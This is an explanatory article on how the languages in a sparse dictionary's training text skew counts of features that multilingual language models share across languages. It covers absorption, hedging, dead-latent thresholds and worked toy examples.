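# How the languages in a sparse dictionary's training data affect counts of features shared across languages

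## What a sparse dictionary is and how it is used to count shared features

A sparse dictionary is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into parts, called features, that a person can interpret. Some features respond to only one language, while others respond to the same thing in many languages, such as "small" in English and "petit" in French. Researchers count the features of each kind to estimate how much a multilingual model uses the same mechanisms for different languages. But the text used to train the dictionary is often mostly English. A language that is rare in that text may get few features of its own, in which case the count reflects the dictionary as well as the model.

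### From activations to latents

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 2,048 entries. It is often hard to name a single entry, or neuron, by looking at the text on which its value is high, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

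*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual explanation, a hypothesis called superposition, which holds that the model represents more things than it has neurons. A space with 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another. Any further direction overlaps with some of the others and interferes with them, which is tolerable only if most of the things the model represents are absent most of the time. Languages should fit this condition well. German particles and Thai politeness markers, for example, rarely appear in the same sentence, so a model should lose little by storing them in overlapping sets of neurons.

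A direction in the model's own activations that stands for something is a feature. If the hypothesis holds, each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few features, each with its own strength, and the task is to recover the features from a large sample of such sums. The commonest tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It encodes the activation vector *x* as a much longer list *z*, most of whose entries are zero, and then decodes *z* into an approximation of *x*. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, write the two steps as

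$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the two matrices *W* and the two offset vectors *b*, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of *z* corresponds to one latent, the learned unit of the dictionary. A latent's row in the encoder matrix and the matching offset determine when it fires, and its column in the decoder matrix is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it does. Andrylie and colleagues use dictionaries with 131,072 latents for each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, or 64 for every dimension of the activations.

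Training aims to make the reconstruction close to the original while keeping few latents active at once. Cunningham and colleagues do this by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of *z*. What the latents stand for depends on the model and on the text that researchers run through it to collect activations, and nobody specifies it in advance.

Researchers usually summarise how well the training went with two numbers. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, and L0 is the mean number of latents active per token across a text sample. Farseen Shaikh, an independent researcher, and two teammates trained dictionaries for Tiny Aya, a small model that Cohere Labs, Cohere's research arm, built for more than 70 languages. Their paper, *Inside Tiny Aya*, reports an explained variance of about 0.95 at an L0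 of about 140.

### Kinds of dictionary

Newer dictionaries mostly control sparsity with a different activation rule. A TopK dictionary keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z* for each token and sets the rest to zero. In the Llama 3.2 1B dictionaries, *k* is 32. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so *k* becomes an average and some tokens have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero.

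The choice of activation rule affects comparisons between languages. Under TopK, no token in any language can have more than *k* active latents. Under the other two rules, one language can have a much higher activation density (the mean number of latents that fire per token) than another. The rule may also change between training and use. Shaikh and colleagues trained with BatchTopK at *k* = 64 but ran the finished dictionaries with JumpReLU thresholds, which were looser and raised the L0 to 140. Some of the extra latents fire weakly and on text in many languages, and the researchers warn that the share of latents they class as universal depends on this setting.

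Dictionaries also differ in what they reconstruct. An autoencoder rebuilds the vector it reads. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP, one of the model's processing blocks, and predicts the block's output, so its latents describe a step of computation rather than a state. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A feature that persists through ten layers then need not appear ten times in a count. A crosscoder learns one shared set of latents for activations from several sources, such as several layers or two versions of a model. Shaikh and colleagues plan to train one for the four regional variants of Tiny Aya, because when dictionaries are trained separately, latent 500 in one has no relation to latent 500 in another.

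### Features and latents

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a direction in the model and for a unit of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues prefer "feature" for the unit and note that others say "latent". For counting, the two need separate names. In their mathematics, Cunningham and colleagues treat the network's unknown features and the dictionary's learned vectors as separate sets, and hope that each unknown feature has a close match among the learned vectors.

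Latents may not match the model's features one for one. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two other latents cover some of the rest, one for contractions such as "we'll" and one for those such as "don't". The dictionary alone cannot show whether the model has one apostrophe feature or three. The same uncertainty applies to a latent for "plural noun" or "question" that fires in some languages but not in others. A claim that some percentage of a model's features are shared across languages is therefore primarily a claim about latents, and it holds for features only to the extent that the latents match them.

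### Why researchers count shared latents

Counts of shared features address an old question about multilingual models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) asks whether Claude, the company's own model, has separate French and Chinese versions running side by side or some common core. If there is a core, what a model learns in one language may be available to it in the others. The same question applies to grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and found that concepts such as number, gender and tense often lie in directions common to many languages.

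Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they applied cross-layer transcoders to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They began with one request, for the opposite of "small", in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 latents in the groups they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three pruned diagrams, which show the latents that matter most for the answer, so the number of shared latents depends on whether one counts all the active ones or only the important ones.

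The researchers then tested how general the pattern was. They used paragraphs on diverse topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude. For each paragraph, they recorded every latent that fired anywhere in it. For each pair of languages, at each layer, they divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either. If 300 latents fire on the English version, 300 on the French and 200 on both, then 400 fire on at least one version and the overlap is one half. Since some latents fire on almost any text, they computed the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline.

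Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the increase was most notable for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet. Lindsey and colleagues plot these results by layer. Anthropic gives the only figure in words in its summary for general readers, where it writes that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features" between languages compared with the smaller model.

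That figure compares two models that also have different dictionaries. The smaller model is probably the 18-layer research model for which Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders alongside those for Haiku. They trained the 18-layer model's transcoders only on pretraining text, with about 3 billion tokens in the largest run and at most 10 million latents. They trained Haiku's on a mix of pretraining and fine-tuning data, with about 16 billion tokens in the largest run and up to 30 million latents. Their description of the training doesn't break down either dataset by language. The dictionaries could therefore account for some of the doubling, but without the language shares it is hard to tell how much, or even whether they raise or lower the ratio.

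Experiments that intervene on the model are less affected by this problem. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the latents for "antonym" and substituted latents for "synonym" that they had found on an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in the right language for each of the three languages tested, but only at about four times the natural activation. This shows that the "synonym" latents have the same effect in all three languages, regardless of how many other latents the dictionary has. The experiment covered only a handful of prompts, and it doesn't measure what percentage of features are shared.

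### Three texts, three language mixes

Any count of shared latents depends on three separate bodies of text, and a phrase like "English-dominated training data" can refer to more than one of them. The model's training text shapes its features. The dictionary's training text, usually far smaller, shapes the latents. Researchers then run the model and dictionary together on a third body of text, the counting text, to see which latents fire in which languages.

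Researchers can vary each of these while holding the others fixed. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varies the model by training new ones on several ratios of English to other languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) keeps the models fixed and compares dictionaries trained on English Wikipedia with dictionaries trained on Wikipedia in 21 languages. A reported effect of "multilingual training" therefore refers to the model's training data in the first kind of study and to the dictionary's in the second.

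In the study by Andrylie and colleagues, the languages of the model, the dictionaries and the count differ widely. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, officially supports eight languages and was also trained on others. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained the dictionaries on English, German, French, Spanish and Italian documents. The count covers fifteen languages, with some 40,000 to 120,000 tokens of each. Ten of the fifteen have no listed share in the dictionaries' training text: Portuguese, Hindi, Thai, Bulgarian, Russian, Turkish, Vietnamese, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Documents labelled as one of the five training languages may well contain stray sentences in these ten, but nobody has published how many.

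Counting shared features on text balanced across languages does not correct for an imbalance in the dictionary's training data, because a few thousand Thai sentences can only activate latents that the dictionary has already learned.

From here on, "language mix" means the share of each language in the dictionary's training text unless stated otherwise. An English-heavy dictionary was trained only or mainly on English, a balanced dictionary on roughly equal amounts of each language it covers, and a per-language dictionary on text in one language.

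### What can go wrong between feature and latent

The simplest fault is a dead latent, one that never fires, or fires below a stated rate, over a stated amount of text. For the Llama 3.2 1B dictionaries, EleutherAI counts a latent as dead if it doesn't fire for 10 million tokens in a row. Whether a latent counts as dead therefore depends on the language of those tokens. A latent for Gujarati verb endings would seem dead on any amount of English news but would fire on the first page of a Gujarati newspaper.

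The opposite case is a missing feature, which the model has but no latent captures. The Tiny Aya dictionaries offer a likely example. Their training text left out Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu, and Shaikh and colleagues infer from this that the dictionaries cannot represent these languages. They report explained variance for each variant of the model but not for each language, and latents that fire across many languages presumably still capture part of a Zulu sentence. The dictionaries would lack anything peculiar to Zulu. The number of dead latents does not reveal such a gap. In these dictionaries at most 0.1% of the 16,384 latents, or about sixteen, are dead, even though the training text left out whole languages.

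Absorption, which is harder to spot, occurs when a general latent stops firing on some of its cases because a more specific latent has taken over its direction there. Suppose a latent fires on plural nouns in English, French and Spanish. If the training text contains enough Spanish for a separate "Spanish plural noun" latent to form, that latent's decoder direction can include the plural part. The general latent is then no longer needed for Spanish plural nouns and stops firing on them. The model still treats plurals alike in all three languages, but they are counted as one latent for English and French and another for Spanish. Ameisen and colleagues list absorption among the known limitations of sparse autoencoders.

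Merging happens when two or more features share one latent because the dictionary has no separate latents for them. Andrylie and colleagues describe several latents that look merged, although they do not use the term. One, in layer 10, is active mainly on Turkish text but reaches higher values on verb endings in Romance languages. It could be a real shared feature, since Turkish verb endings also carry a lot of information. A latent in layer 8 is harder to explain as a shared feature because it responds mostly to Japanese but also strongly to certain Bulgarian word parts. Merging would be expected for these two languages, since neither has a listed share in that dictionary's training text. Nobody has checked whether the model itself represents the Japanese and Bulgarian features separately.

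Absorption and merging both change how many languages a latent seems to respond to, so they can affect the two statistics that most studies report. The shared fraction is the share of a dictionary's counted latents that fire across many languages under a stated rule. Pairwise overlap is the share of latents active in one language that are also active in another.

### What the main dictionaries were trained on

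How much of this to expect from a given dictionary depends on the mix of languages in its training data, which some published descriptions give more precisely than others. Exact shares are available for EleutherAI's corpus, but they are shares of rows, which are roughly documents, and documents in different languages may differ in length. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope, a similar set for Llama 3.1 8B, the descriptions below are second-hand and give no numbers. Andrylie and colleagues describe Gemma Scope's training data as "mainly" English. *Multilingual Steering by Design* calls Llama Scope's training data "English-skewed", while its abstract describes most sparse autoencoders as trained only on English.

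Training a dictionary mostly on English differs from training it only on English, because the amount of text in a language can matter as well as its share. The 21-language dictionaries were trained on about 123 million tokens from a selection of 2.1 billion, or close to 6 million per language if divided evenly. A language that makes up 1% of a billion-token corpus has 10 million tokens. A dictionary trained on a large, mostly English corpus may therefore have had more Danish in its training data than one trained on a smaller, balanced corpus.

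| Dictionaries | Model | Training text | Language mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | See language mix | Mainly English, according to Andrylie and colleagues; no shares given there |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | See language mix | English-skewed, according to *Multilingual Steering by Design*; no shares given there |
| EleutherAI's | Llama 3.2 1B | RedPajama-v2, 10B sample | English 74.0%, German 8.3%, Spanish 7.2%, French 6.8%, Italian 3.7% (by rows) |
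| 21-language suite | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Wikipedia, about 123 million tokens | Equal parts of 21 languages |
| English-only twin of that suite | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Wikipedia, about 123 million tokens | English only |
| Tiny Aya set | Tiny Aya, four variants | CulturaX | Balanced over 61 languages; six African languages absent |
| Anthropic's transcoders | 18-layer research model | Pretraining text, about 3 billion tokens in the largest run | Undisclosed in the training details |
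| Anthropic's transcoders | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Pretraining and fine-tuning text, about 16 billion tokens in the largest run | Undisclosed in the training details |

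## Theory: what the training objective does with a rare language

*Multilingual Steering by Design* argues that in a dictionary trained only on English, features that are frequent in English dominate, while the rarer features of other languages are weak or collapse. The paper gives this as a reason to train on many languages but does not measure it. Much of the argument follows from the training loss.

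### What a latent is worth

That quantity is a loss averaged over all the tokens in the dictionary's training text. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocating latents to features. They assume that each latent serves a single feature and that features lie at right angles to one another, so the loss on a token is the sum of the losses on the features present in it. If feature *i* is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens and has $n_i$ of the dictionary's *N* latents, the average loss is

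$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains each time the feature appears.

In the simplest case, a feature is either absent or present at strength 1. Without a latent, the feature adds 1 to the loss every time it appears. With one latent, the reconstruction is perfect and only the sparsity penalty λ remains, so the latent lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature appears. A second latent for the same feature doesn't lower the loss further. With *N* latents, the best allocation therefore gives one to each of the *N* most frequent features and none to the rest.

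Michaud and colleagues don't discuss languages, but it is easy to add them. In a mixed corpus, a feature's frequency is a weighted sum over languages,

$$p_i = \sum_\ell q_\ell\, r_{i\ell}$$

where $q_\ell$ is the language's share of the text and $r_{i\ell}$ is the rate at which the feature appears within that language. For a feature that occurs in only one language, the sum has a single term, and a latent for it is worth about *q* × *r* × *g*, where *g* is the reduction in loss each time it fires.

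Suppose English makes up 90% of the text and Yoruba 0.1%. An English latent that fires on one English token in a thousand has an overall rate of 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. A Yoruba latent that fires on one Yoruba token in a hundred has an overall rate of 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. If *g* is the same for both, the Yoruba latent is ten times as useful within its own language but only one ninetieth as useful to the dictionary overall. If the text were split equally among 61 languages, each would have a share of about 0.0164, and the Yoruba latent would be ten times as useful as the English one. The two latents are equally useful when Yoruba's share is a tenth of English's.

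A larger *g* could make up for a low rate. A feature of strength *a* adds *a*² to the loss when it is missing and λ*a* when a latent reproduces it, so *g* grows roughly as *a*². To close a gap of 90 to 1, the Yoruba feature would have to be about nine and a half times as strong as the English one, which seems implausible as a general rule.

The same arithmetic suggests that a dictionary will still learn some latents for a rare language. A latent that fires on nearly every Yoruba token has an overall firing rate of about 0.001, slightly above that of the English latent in the example. A dictionary trained on this text could well have a latent that identifies Yoruba but very few that distinguish between different kinds of Yoruba text.

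### How rare is too rare

In 2024, Anthropic researchers measured how a concept's frequency relates to its chance of getting a latent in three dictionaries for the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurs in a proxy for the dictionaries' training text. To decide whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they had a language model describe the latents that fired most strongly on it, and a person judged whether the descriptions singled out that concept.

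In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a latent for a concept passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. As a rule of thumb, then, a dictionary needs around a billion living latents to give a concept that appears once in a billion tokens its own latent. For a feature of a single language, it needs about 1/(*q* × *r*) living latents, so halving the language's share doubles the number needed.

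| Latent | Rate, 90% English and 0.1% Yoruba | Living latents needed | Rate, 61 equal languages | Living latents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, fires on 0.1% of English tokens | 0.0009 | 1,100 | 0.000016 | 61,000 |
| Yoruba, fires on 1% of Yoruba tokens | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.00016 | 6,100 |

A dictionary with 16,384 latents, like those for Tiny Aya, would have the English latent but not the Yoruba one if its text were mostly English. If its text were balanced, it would have the Yoruba latent but not the English one. A dictionary with 131,072 latents, like EleutherAI's for Llama 3.2 1B, might have both even if its text were mostly English. These estimates are rough because the rule comes from single English words and dictionaries with millions of latents, and nobody seems to have checked it on grammatical features in other languages.

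A more serious difficulty is that Anthropic trained these dictionaries on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's own pretraining data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The researchers say they can't tell which of the two frequencies matters. Rare languages pose the same problem, because a model trained on little Yoruba may have few Yoruba features for any dictionary to find. But a dictionary can also miss concepts the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

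A dictionary may still be able to reconstruct a concept that has no latent of its own. In the Anthropic team's example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Similarly, latents for "plural" and "Yoruba" could together carry some of the information about a Yoruba plural. Losing a latent is therefore certain to affect a count of latents, but it may not make the reconstruction much worse.

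Michaud and colleagues note that their model agrees with the 2024 finding that dictionaries learn concepts roughly in order of frequency. They also show how this rule could be too optimistic. Some features may be curves or surfaces rather than single directions. For example, a circle could represent the days of the week. When they trained small dictionaries on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs. If many common features are like this, extra latents would divide those features more finely instead of representing rarer features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features because a single common curved feature took up most of the remaining latents.

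This would mean that a larger dictionary helps a rare language less than the rule of thumb suggests. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they also let the points' distance from the centre vary, which may be closer to real models, the loss levelled off after a few latents.

The argument so far describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. The Anthropic researchers suggest that if a feature must appear some fixed number of times before a dictionary learns it, the amount of text needed grows in proportion to the number of features. With the same language mix, a latent that fires on one token in 100,000 overall would fire about 1,200 times in 123 million tokens and 100,000 times in 10 billion.

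### Latents that only look dead

The rule of thumb counts only living latents, and large dictionaries can have many dead ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures during training, and notes that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's dictionary were alive. But a latent for one language can count as dead even on text that includes that language.

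The training settings in *Multilingual Steering by Design* include a dead-latent threshold of 0.0001 and a window of 1,000 training steps. Each step covers 4,096 tokens, so the window covers about 4.1 million. A latent that fires on 0.2% of the tokens in one of the 21 equally represented languages, and never in the others, has an overall firing rate of 0.002/21, or about 0.000095. That is just under the threshold, but the latent still fires about 390 times in the window.

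To stay above this threshold, a latent specific to one of the 21 languages has to fire on at least 0.21% of that language's tokens. In a dictionary trained only on English, 0.01% is enough. If researchers counted dead latents in both dictionaries at the same threshold, the multilingual one could look worse merely because its latents are more specialised. Under EleutherAI's rule, the latent in the example would count as alive, because it would fire about 950 times in 10 million tokens.

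The threshold also looks high for the size of the dictionary. The Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries in this suite have eight latents for each of the model's 4,096 dimensions, or 32,768 in total. If the rule of thumb holds at this size, they should be able to learn features that appear on one token in 33,000, which is about a third of the rate needed to count as alive. In a published table, the label would do little more than mislead readers. But if the training code reset the latents it flagged, it would erase latents for less common features as they formed.

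### Absorption

The frequency argument assumes that each latent serves one feature. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption breaks this assumption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that absorption can lower the loss. They consider a parent feature $f_1$ and a child feature $f_2$ that appears only when the parent does, as "short" appears only when "starts with S" does. Both features have strength 1 and lie at right angles. A number δ between 0 and 1 gives the degree of absorption, and the two latents have these encoder directions *e* and decoder directions *d*:

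$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

When only the parent is present, the parent latent fires at 1 and the reconstruction is exact. When both are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1. The child latent's decoder supplies the missing δ of the parent direction, so the reconstruction is again exact. The average sparsity penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

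$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with the parent alone. The penalty falls as δ rises, at a rate of $p_{11}$, so the loss is lowest at full absorption, when the parent latent is silent wherever the child appears.

The proof covers only encoders and decoders of this form, with an L1 penalty and a strict hierarchy. It doesn't show that training will reach this solution, but the toy experiments in *A is for Absorption* suggest that it does. Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary with four latents on four artificial features. When the features appeared independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature (the child) appeared only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. The effect was weaker when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the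 time, with the parent's latent firing at 0.67 when both were present and 1.00 when the parent appeared alone.

The same pattern occurs in real language models. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with "s" but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder contains a small part of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that part, switching off the "short" latent no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more in wider or sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it excludes cases where the parent latent still fires weakly.

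These experiments all concern the spelling of tokens in the Latin alphabet. To apply them to languages, we have to assume that a general grammatical feature is the parent and its version in one language is the child. The saving from absorption is then proportional to how often the child appears, which depends on the language's share of the text. Absorption should therefore affect common languages first. A rare language is unaffected as long as the dictionary has no separate latent for that language's version of the feature.

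### Hedging, a form of merging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when a child feature has no latent, part of it can end up in a latent for something else. They call this hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. When there are too few latents, a latent that reproduces one feature well and a related feature slightly can have a lower error than a latent for the first feature alone. Hedging is worst in narrow dictionaries, so making a dictionary narrower to reduce absorption increases hedging.

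Their simplest experiment has two features and a single latent. When the features appeared independently, the latent learned only the more frequent one. In a second version, one feature (the parent) appeared on 25% of samples, and the other (the child) appeared on a fifth of those and never without the parent. The latent then pointed mainly along the parent direction, with about a quarter as much of the child direction mixed in. The latent also mixed features that were correlated but could each appear alone, although a strong enough sparsity penalty could prevent this. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent learned one feature with a negative component of the other.

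A short calculation gives the size of the mixture. If one ignores the sparsity penalty and the offsets, the best direction for a single latent is the leading eigenvector of

$$\begin{pmatrix} p_1 & p_{11} \\ p_{11} & p_{11} \end{pmatrix}$$

where $p_1$ is the overall frequency of the parent. With the values from the experiment, 0.25 and 0.05, the child's weight comes to 0.24 times the parent's, close to what Chanin and colleagues observed. For a rare child the ratio is approximately $p_{11}/p_1$, the fraction of the parent's appearances in which the child is also present. If Yoruba accounts for one plural noun in a thousand, a general plural latent would contain only about a thousandth as much of the Yoruba part as of the shared part. For a very rare language, merging of this kind is hard to distinguish from a missing feature.

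To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to a copy of each, and trained both versions on another 250 million. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the old latents shifted this way more than chance would explain at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents. The effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below.

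Hedging doesn't readily explain the Japanese and Bulgarian latent that Andrylie and colleagues found. Japanese and Bulgarian features almost never appear on the same token, so they are negatively correlated, and hedging would mix in a small negative amount of the other language's feature, not a positive one. The latent could arise if both languages' features are children of the same parent feature, such as "text in a script other than Latin". The two features might also point in similar directions in the model, which can't happen in the toy models because all their features are at right angles.

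### A plural feature in English, German and Yoruba

Suppose a model represents every plural noun as the sum of two directions, one shared by all languages and one specific to how the noun's language marks plurals. English mostly adds an ending, German uses several endings and vowel changes, and Yoruba puts a separate word, *àwọn*, before the noun. Assume the two directions are equally strong and that, in each language, one token in twenty is a plural noun. The dictionary's training text is 90% English, 9.9% German and 0.1% Yoruba.

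| Language-specific part of the plural | Overall rate, English-heavy text | Living latents needed | Overall rate, equal thirds | Living latents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.045 | 22 | 0.017 | 60 |
| German | 0.005 | 200 | 0.017 | 60 |
| Yoruba | 0.00005 | 20,000 | 0.017 | 60 |

By the rule of thumb, a dictionary with 16,384 living latents would have one for English plurals and one for German plurals but none for Yoruba plurals. Absorption would then add the shared direction to the English and German latents, and a general plural latent would stop firing on English and German. It would fire only on Yoruba plurals, at an overall rate of 0.00005, too low for the dictionary to keep it. The dictionary might then have no plural latent that fires on Yoruba, even though the model treats plurals alike in all three languages. In a corpus with dozens of small languages, the general latent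 would probably survive, because it would fire on plurals in all the languages too rare to have their own plural latents.

A very narrow dictionary might have room for only one plural latent. Extending the eigenvector calculation to three languages gives a latent equal to the shared direction plus 0.94 times the English part, 0.06 times the German part and 0.0005 times the Yoruba part. It would respond about half as strongly to a Yoruba plural as to an English one. If each language made up a third of the training data, each part would have a weight of one third, and the latent would respond equally to plurals in all three.

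Balanced text doesn't guarantee a shared latent either. In the wide dictionary with equal thirds, each of the three languages would have its own plural latent, and together these could absorb every case in which a general plural latent would otherwise fire. This affects counts of shared features differently from a missing Yoruba latent.

The support for these steps varies. Michaud and colleagues prove the ordering by frequency, and the 2024 absorption paper proves the saving from absorption, both for idealised features. The mixing of features in a narrow dictionary has been shown in a toy model, and the three-language weights extend that result by calculation. Dictionaries for real models show both absorption and hedging, but the published cases involve features such as first letters and web-page code. It is still conjecture that models store plurals as a shared part plus a language part,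 and that training on a real multilingual corpus follows these steps.

### Learning shared features from English alone

A dictionary can arguably learn a shared feature without training data in the rare language. English text contains plenty of plurals, so a dictionary can learn the plural direction from English, and the resulting latent will also fire on Yoruba. In the formula for $p_i$, removing Yoruba from the example lowers the frequency of the shared plural feature by only 0.1%.

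The "synonym" experiment by Lindsey and colleagues and the shared grammatical directions that Brinkmann and colleagues found both support this view. The objection seems right about the shared part of a feature, so the frequency argument applies mainly to what is specific to a rare language.

But a latent learned from English can include a part specific to English. In text that is entirely English, the shared part of the plural and the English part always appear together, so the dictionary can't separate them and will learn one latent that points along their sum. On a Yoruba plural, only the shared part matches, and if the two parts are equally strong, the latent's input is half what it is on an English plural. That may not be enough to pass a JumpReLU threshold or to rank among the *k* largest entries under TopK. Some text in other languages would help, even if it were too little to produce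 latents for those languages, because the shared part would then appear without the English part.

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) ran a partial test with Gemma Scope dictionaries in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*. They took English phrases on which a latent fired at more than 80% of its maximum, machine-translated them into nine languages, and measured how strongly the same latents fired on the translations. In layer 6, activations were 26% lower in Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi than in Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian. The gap was 20% in layer 25. So latents from a mainly English dictionary fire on translations, but less strongly in languages with less training data.

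The dictionary may not be the main cause. An English component in the latents would weaken the response to Spanish as well as to Malayalam, so it doesn't by itself explain a gap between them. Sin and colleagues also compared the model's activations on English phrases and their translations without a dictionary. In the middle layers, similarity was lowest for Malayalam and Marathi, which suggests that part of the gap comes from the model or from poorer translations. Sin and colleagues warn that translation errors may distort the results for these languages.

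The objection also does not apply to features that several languages share with each other but not with English. Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese all use classifiers, words that go with a number and depend on the kind of thing counted. A model could easily have a classifier feature shared by all five. Andrylie and colleagues include these languages in their count, but the five European languages listed for EleutherAI's training text have no comparable system from which a dictionary could learn the feature.

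## How gaps in a dictionary change the count of shared features

If a dictionary has no latent for classifiers, the count misses a feature that five languages share. The effect on the reported percentage depends on which other features the dictionary misses and on the rule for deciding when a latent is shared. Nobody knows how many features a real model shares across languages, so an invented model is the easiest way to see how large the errors can be.

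### An invented model with 1,000 features

Suppose a model handles ten languages, including English and Yoruba, and has 1,000 features. All ten languages share 600 of them, and each language has another 40 of its own. The true shared fraction is 60%.

A dictionary trained mostly on English would have latents for most of the features that occur in English but few of the others, because rare features are the last to get latents. Suppose it has latents for 580 of the shared features, 38 of the English-only features and 4 of the features specific to each of the other nine languages. Even with a perfect counting rule, 580 of the 654 latents, or 89%, would then count as shared.

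The 324 missing features of the nine smaller languages account for nearly all of the error. Training on balanced text would not necessarily recover them. In balanced text, a shared feature is ten times as frequent as a comparable feature of one language, because it occurs in all ten languages. A dictionary with only 654 latents might therefore still learn 580 shared features and only seven or eight specific to each language, so the shared proportion would again be 89%. The bias can thus come from the dictionary's size as well as the mix of languages in its training text.

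Suppose the English-heavy dictionary also splits its 38 English features into 300 finer latents, such as separate latents for several kinds of phrasal verb. The count becomes 580 of 916, or 63%. That is close to the true 60% only because two errors nearly cancel. The dictionary has too many latents for English (300 for the model's 40 features) and too few for the other nine languages together (36 for the model's 360 features). Reporting a count for each language alongside the percentage would reveal both errors.

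The splitting step has a little support. Andrylie and colleagues speculate that English-specific latents may be more granular than others because English dominates the training text of both the model and the dictionaries. But shared features are even more frequent than English ones, so a dictionary may well split them too. If it split the 580 shared features by the same factor of about eight, the shared fraction would be 93%. The two errors cancel only if English features split much more finely than shared ones, which is unclear.

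### Entropy of firing counts

With a real dictionary, researchers have to infer which latents are shared from the text on which they fire. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a latent's firing is spread over languages. If $N_\ell(f)$ is the number of text sequences in language $\ell$ on which latent *f* fires, and there are *n* languages, then

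$$s_\ell(f) = \frac{N_\ell(f)}{\sum_m N_m(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_\ell s_\ell(f)\,\log s_\ell(f)$$

The quantity *s* is the latent's firing in one language divided by its total firing across all languages. *H* runs from 0, for a latent that fires in a single language, to 1, for one that fires equally in all. With ten languages, *H* is 0.30 for a latent that fires equally in two and 0.70 for one that fires equally in five.

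Because *N* is a raw count, it grows with the amount of text. If the counting text had ten times as much English as each of the other nine languages, a latent that fired at the same rate everywhere would score 0.75 instead of 1. The transcoder study avoids this by counting on 600,000 sequences of 16 tokens, balanced across five languages. Balancing the text does not correct for differences in activation density between languages. If the latent fired ten times as often on English sequences as on those in each other language, it would again score 0.75.

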